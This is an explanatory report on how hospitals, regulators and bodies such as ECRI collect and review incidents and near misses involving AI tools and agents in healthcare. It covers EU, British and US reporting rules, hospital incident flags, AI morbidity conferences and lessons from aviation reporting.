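ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate the devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker wants buyers to work out how they would notice a failure and who is allowed to switch a device off.

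### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report more near misses. Its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, even if they did not. Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report, with shorter deadlines for deaths and serious threats to public health. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. These reports could reveal that an agent has begun to fail more often, if the manufacturer counts the failures.

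The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the duty applies only once harm has occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. A near miss would usually not qualify. For AI systems that are already medical devices, the 2024 text limits the duty to those infringements and leaves the reporting of injuries to device law.

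The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which included medical devices in the 2024 Act. Hospitals should therefore not expect the AI Act to produce many incident reports before then.

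Great Britain strengthened its device rules in June 2025. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), including events that might have led to serious harm. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Patients and clinicians can report device problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and NHS staff in England can record near misses in the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Someone who notices an agent's mistake can use these routes, but manufacturers' duties depend on whether the agent is a device.

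### Voluntary reporting

In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that develops standards for medical AI, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. As Joyce and colleagues describe it, the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events, and encourages hospitals to report them voluntarily and confidentially. Outdated recommendations would fit this description, but a handoff that failed because people misunderstood each other, even though the software worked, might not.

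Hospitals can report errors and near misses involving AI to ECRI, which extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover them on August 25 (ECRI, 2026). The network has collected reports of device problems since 1972. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

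This could help a small clinic that cannot investigate an AI system itself. It could also reveal that several hospitals have had the same problem, which none of them could discover from its own records. But ECRI can't require hospitals to take part, so the number of reports is not a measure of how common a problem is.

The organisation also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in healthcare quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small and may not represent hospitals in general, but it is striking that so many were unsure when their job is often to know about such errors.

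### Making AI visible in incident reports

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, is adding an AI flag to its existing incident forms. When someone ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with the two people responsible for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Joyce and colleagues recommend this approach because staff do not have to learn a second reporting system.

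MedStar Health, another hospital system, has a similar mechanism. Raj Ratwani, who studies human factors there, called it a "weak solution" because staff may not connect a problem with the AI (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). MedStar is therefore developing a programme to test its AI tools regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

A searchable inventory of every AI tool in use could make the flag more effective. Joyce and colleagues would have it list each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable owner. Many hospitals' inventories also include the version and known risks. A safety officer who received a report about an overdue blood test could then check whether an agent was managing that clinic's reminders, even if the nurse who filed the report had never heard of the agent. The officer would need past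 versions of the inventory, since the hospital might have replaced the agent by then.

Joyce and colleagues also suggest a "thumbs up/thumbs down" button for outputs that seem wrong or strange. A doctor could press it in a second, whereas an incident form might take several minutes. Doctors could use the button to report a badly written summary or an unnecessary alert, but not an alert that never appeared. A thumbs down also doesn't explain what was wrong, so someone has to look at the output and decide whether it was a near miss.

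Duke keeps concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool being hard to use, in a separate collection so that they don't inflate the safety figures. Staff still need to read both collections together, because a confusing screen may be the first sign of a handoff problem. Duke's dashboards show events, including near misses, by severity, tool and location, with counts adjusted so that they can be compared.

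### A morbidity and mortality conference for AI

The people who receive a flagged case need a way to investigate it. Mui and colleagues propose an AI morbidity and mortality conference, in which clinicians, pharmacists, software specialists and safety staff review a case without assigning blame. Each review should result in a corrective action with a deadline and a named person responsible for it.

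The clinician who noticed the problem would describe it on an intake form and cite evidence that the output was unsafe. Staff would preserve the input, the output and any logs. Investigators could then check whether the hospital had approved the tool for that purpose and whether existing monitoring should have detected the failure. If the logs were missing, investigators would continue the review and record their absence as a possible weakness in the hospital's controls.

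Mui and colleagues classify each event in four parts. In one of their examples, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Her records give the dose but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle says daily. Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and daily doses can be fatal. The AI recommends renewing the daily prescription.

| Part | What it identifies | The methotrexate case |
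| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a pill bottle with a daily schedule |
| Mechanism | How the AI or the workflow created the risk | The AI trusted the bottle and did not recognise a well-known danger. |
| Clinical pathway | How the failure affected care | An unsafe recommendation that the doctor might accept |
| Corrective action | What the hospital should change | An automatic check of how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk renewals |

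Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps reviewers choose a remedy. Completing this patient's records would protect her, but an automatic check would also protect the next patient with a mislabelled bottle if the AI made the same mistake.

Two clinicians used the scheme on five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that other hospitals could use it consistently, because both raters, Paulius Mui and Sanjay Basu, co-wrote the paper. The cases came from prompts the researchers gave to two AI models, not from patients. Each involved one unsafe answer about medication, so the trial did not test whether reviewers would agree about a failure that developed over weeks.

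An agent's failure could be much harder to classify. In the case of the travelling warfarin patient, one reviewer might name the trip as the trigger, and another the infection that made an earlier test necessary. They could also disagree about whether the mechanism was the postponed test or the closed reminder. A hospital that used the scheme for agents should add a timeline showing the agent's actions and the obligations still open at each point.

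Investigators can sometimes test their explanation by repeating the event. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, suggest recreating the conditions of an AI error and changing one component at a time. They take the idea from drug safety, where doctors may stop a drug and give it again to see whether a reaction returns. To repeat an agent's failure, investigators would need the patient's record as it was on the day of the failure, because today's record would include results the agent could not have seen.

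Mui and colleagues recommend that the review group be independent of the AI's developers and vendors and have authority to assign corrections. The group should also decide in advance which events to report to the vendor or a regulator. Even then, it will mostly see cases in which a clinician recognised the AI's involvement.

### Rules that judge one event at a time

A group that reviews individual cases can also miss harm spread across many patients. Gomez and colleagues studied this problem in a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents, none of them clinical.

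In one incident, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might receive a moderate severity score, but the total harm was much greater. The framework includes a rule for grouping incidents with the same root cause, so assessors can judge their combined severity. California's AI safety law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no such rule. EU financial regulation requires firms to combine related computer failures.

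The same approach would suit hospitals. If a changed laboratory code causes an agent to miss a mildly abnormal result in each of 300 patients, reviewers who examine each case separately might find no serious event in any of them. A single review of the shared cause would be quicker and more likely to lead to a fix.

Gomez and colleagues also describe "standing conditions", continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots. A rule that treats such harm as an event will trigger either constantly or never. They propose setting a tolerance and reporting when the rate of harm exceeds it or rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, a clinic might require an investigation if its agent closed more than five in every 1,000 tasks while a test was still outstanding.

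Gomez and colleagues say that no AI incident framework works this way yet. The EU's medical device rules on rising numbers of incidents come close, but they cover only devices, and a manufacturer has to recognise the incidents before it can detect a rise.

One of the ten cases was a failure to escalate. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The framework excluded the case because the AI had not caused the violence. A clinical rule with the same test might exclude an agent's failure to pass on a dangerously high potassium result, since the agent did not cause the high level. A better test would be whether the agent was supposed to alert someone and whether an alert could have prevented harm.

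The paper is better at identifying gaps than at showing that its own criteria work. The researchers chose the incidents and made the judgments themselves. They report that grouping allowed the deepfake case to reach the severity needed for escalation. However, they also report that the case did not reach that level in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

### What makes people report

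Organisations can learn a lot from each other's near misses if they hear about them, as an example from aviation shows. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

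The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally does not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within 10 days.

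This separation addresses a conflict that Wei and Heim (2025) describe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine industries. Few reporting systems are good at both helping people learn from mistakes and holding someone responsible for them, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information to the agency that could impose it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In healthcare, a nurse could report a confusing handoff confidentially to ECRI, while the manufacturer would still have to report a death to the FDA.

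Aviation also collects reports from people in many jobs. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and controllers. In one study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. A health system could invite reports from pharmacists, receptionists and patients. Patients may not know that software read their scan, but they see the messages an agent sends them and may be the first to notice if the messages stop.

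The wildlife study estimated that 91% of collisions were reported, but bird strikes are easier to notice than an AI agent's omissions because they are distinct events that often leave visible damage. A doctor who never learns of an abnormal result because the agent didn't mention it can't report the omission, even confidentially. Confidential reporting is most useful for near misses and handoff problems that staff notice but prefer not to discuss.

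### Liability, workload and secrecy

Fear of blame remains a serious obstacle in healthcare. ECRI listed a culture of blame among its ten leading patient safety concerns for 2026, along with a failure to recognise and report harm. Clinicians may also fear lawsuits, which an agreement with a regulator would not prevent. A 2005 American law protects certain information that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, and Mui and colleagues believe that an AI conference could qualify. The protection does not cover original medical records, so patients can still find out what happened in their own care, but it may keep other patients from learning that a tool has repeatedly failed.

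Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protections for hospitals that share information about AI failures. The protection should apply only if the hospital or company reports promptly and corrects the fault. Otherwise, it could protect a company that ignored repeated warnings about the same problem.

Contracts can also leave hospitals responsible for failures they cannot investigate. Ratwani said that vendors of electronic health records typically include clauses that protect them from liability, and that he sees something similar with AI. He wants vendors and hospitals to share responsibility. A vendor that might have to pay for a failure would have more reason to look for its cause, but might also be more reluctant to admit the failure.

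Vendors often have the evidence investigators need. A hospital may know that a patient bled, but only the vendor can see that the agent made the same mistake at 20 other hospitals. Gomez and colleagues argue that this imbalance justifies mandatory reporting, because AI developers can see most hazards first but have the least incentive to disclose them. Trade secrets justify limiting who sees the details, but not withholding them from investigators. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to keep logs for an agreed period, disclose version changes, and give investigators access under a confidentiality agreement.

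Reviewing every event would take a lot of staff time. If each review conference occupies six people for an hour and takes four hours to prepare, 40 near misses a month would require 400 hours of work. If 30 of them resulted from the same alarm setting, the hospital could review those together and hold only 11 conferences, which would take 110 hours. It could reduce the work further by counting minor errors without a full review, as long as someone checks whether they have a common cause.

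Nobody has yet shown that AI flags or morbidity conferences reduce harm to patients, so a hospital has good reason to start with a small programme. A hospital that finds a fault pays for the investigation and takes the legal risk, but it may already have protected its own patients by switching the agent off. If it also reports the fault outside the hospital, most of the patients who benefit will be at other hospitals. This is a strong argument for free services such as ECRI's and for requiring manufacturers to pass on what they learn.
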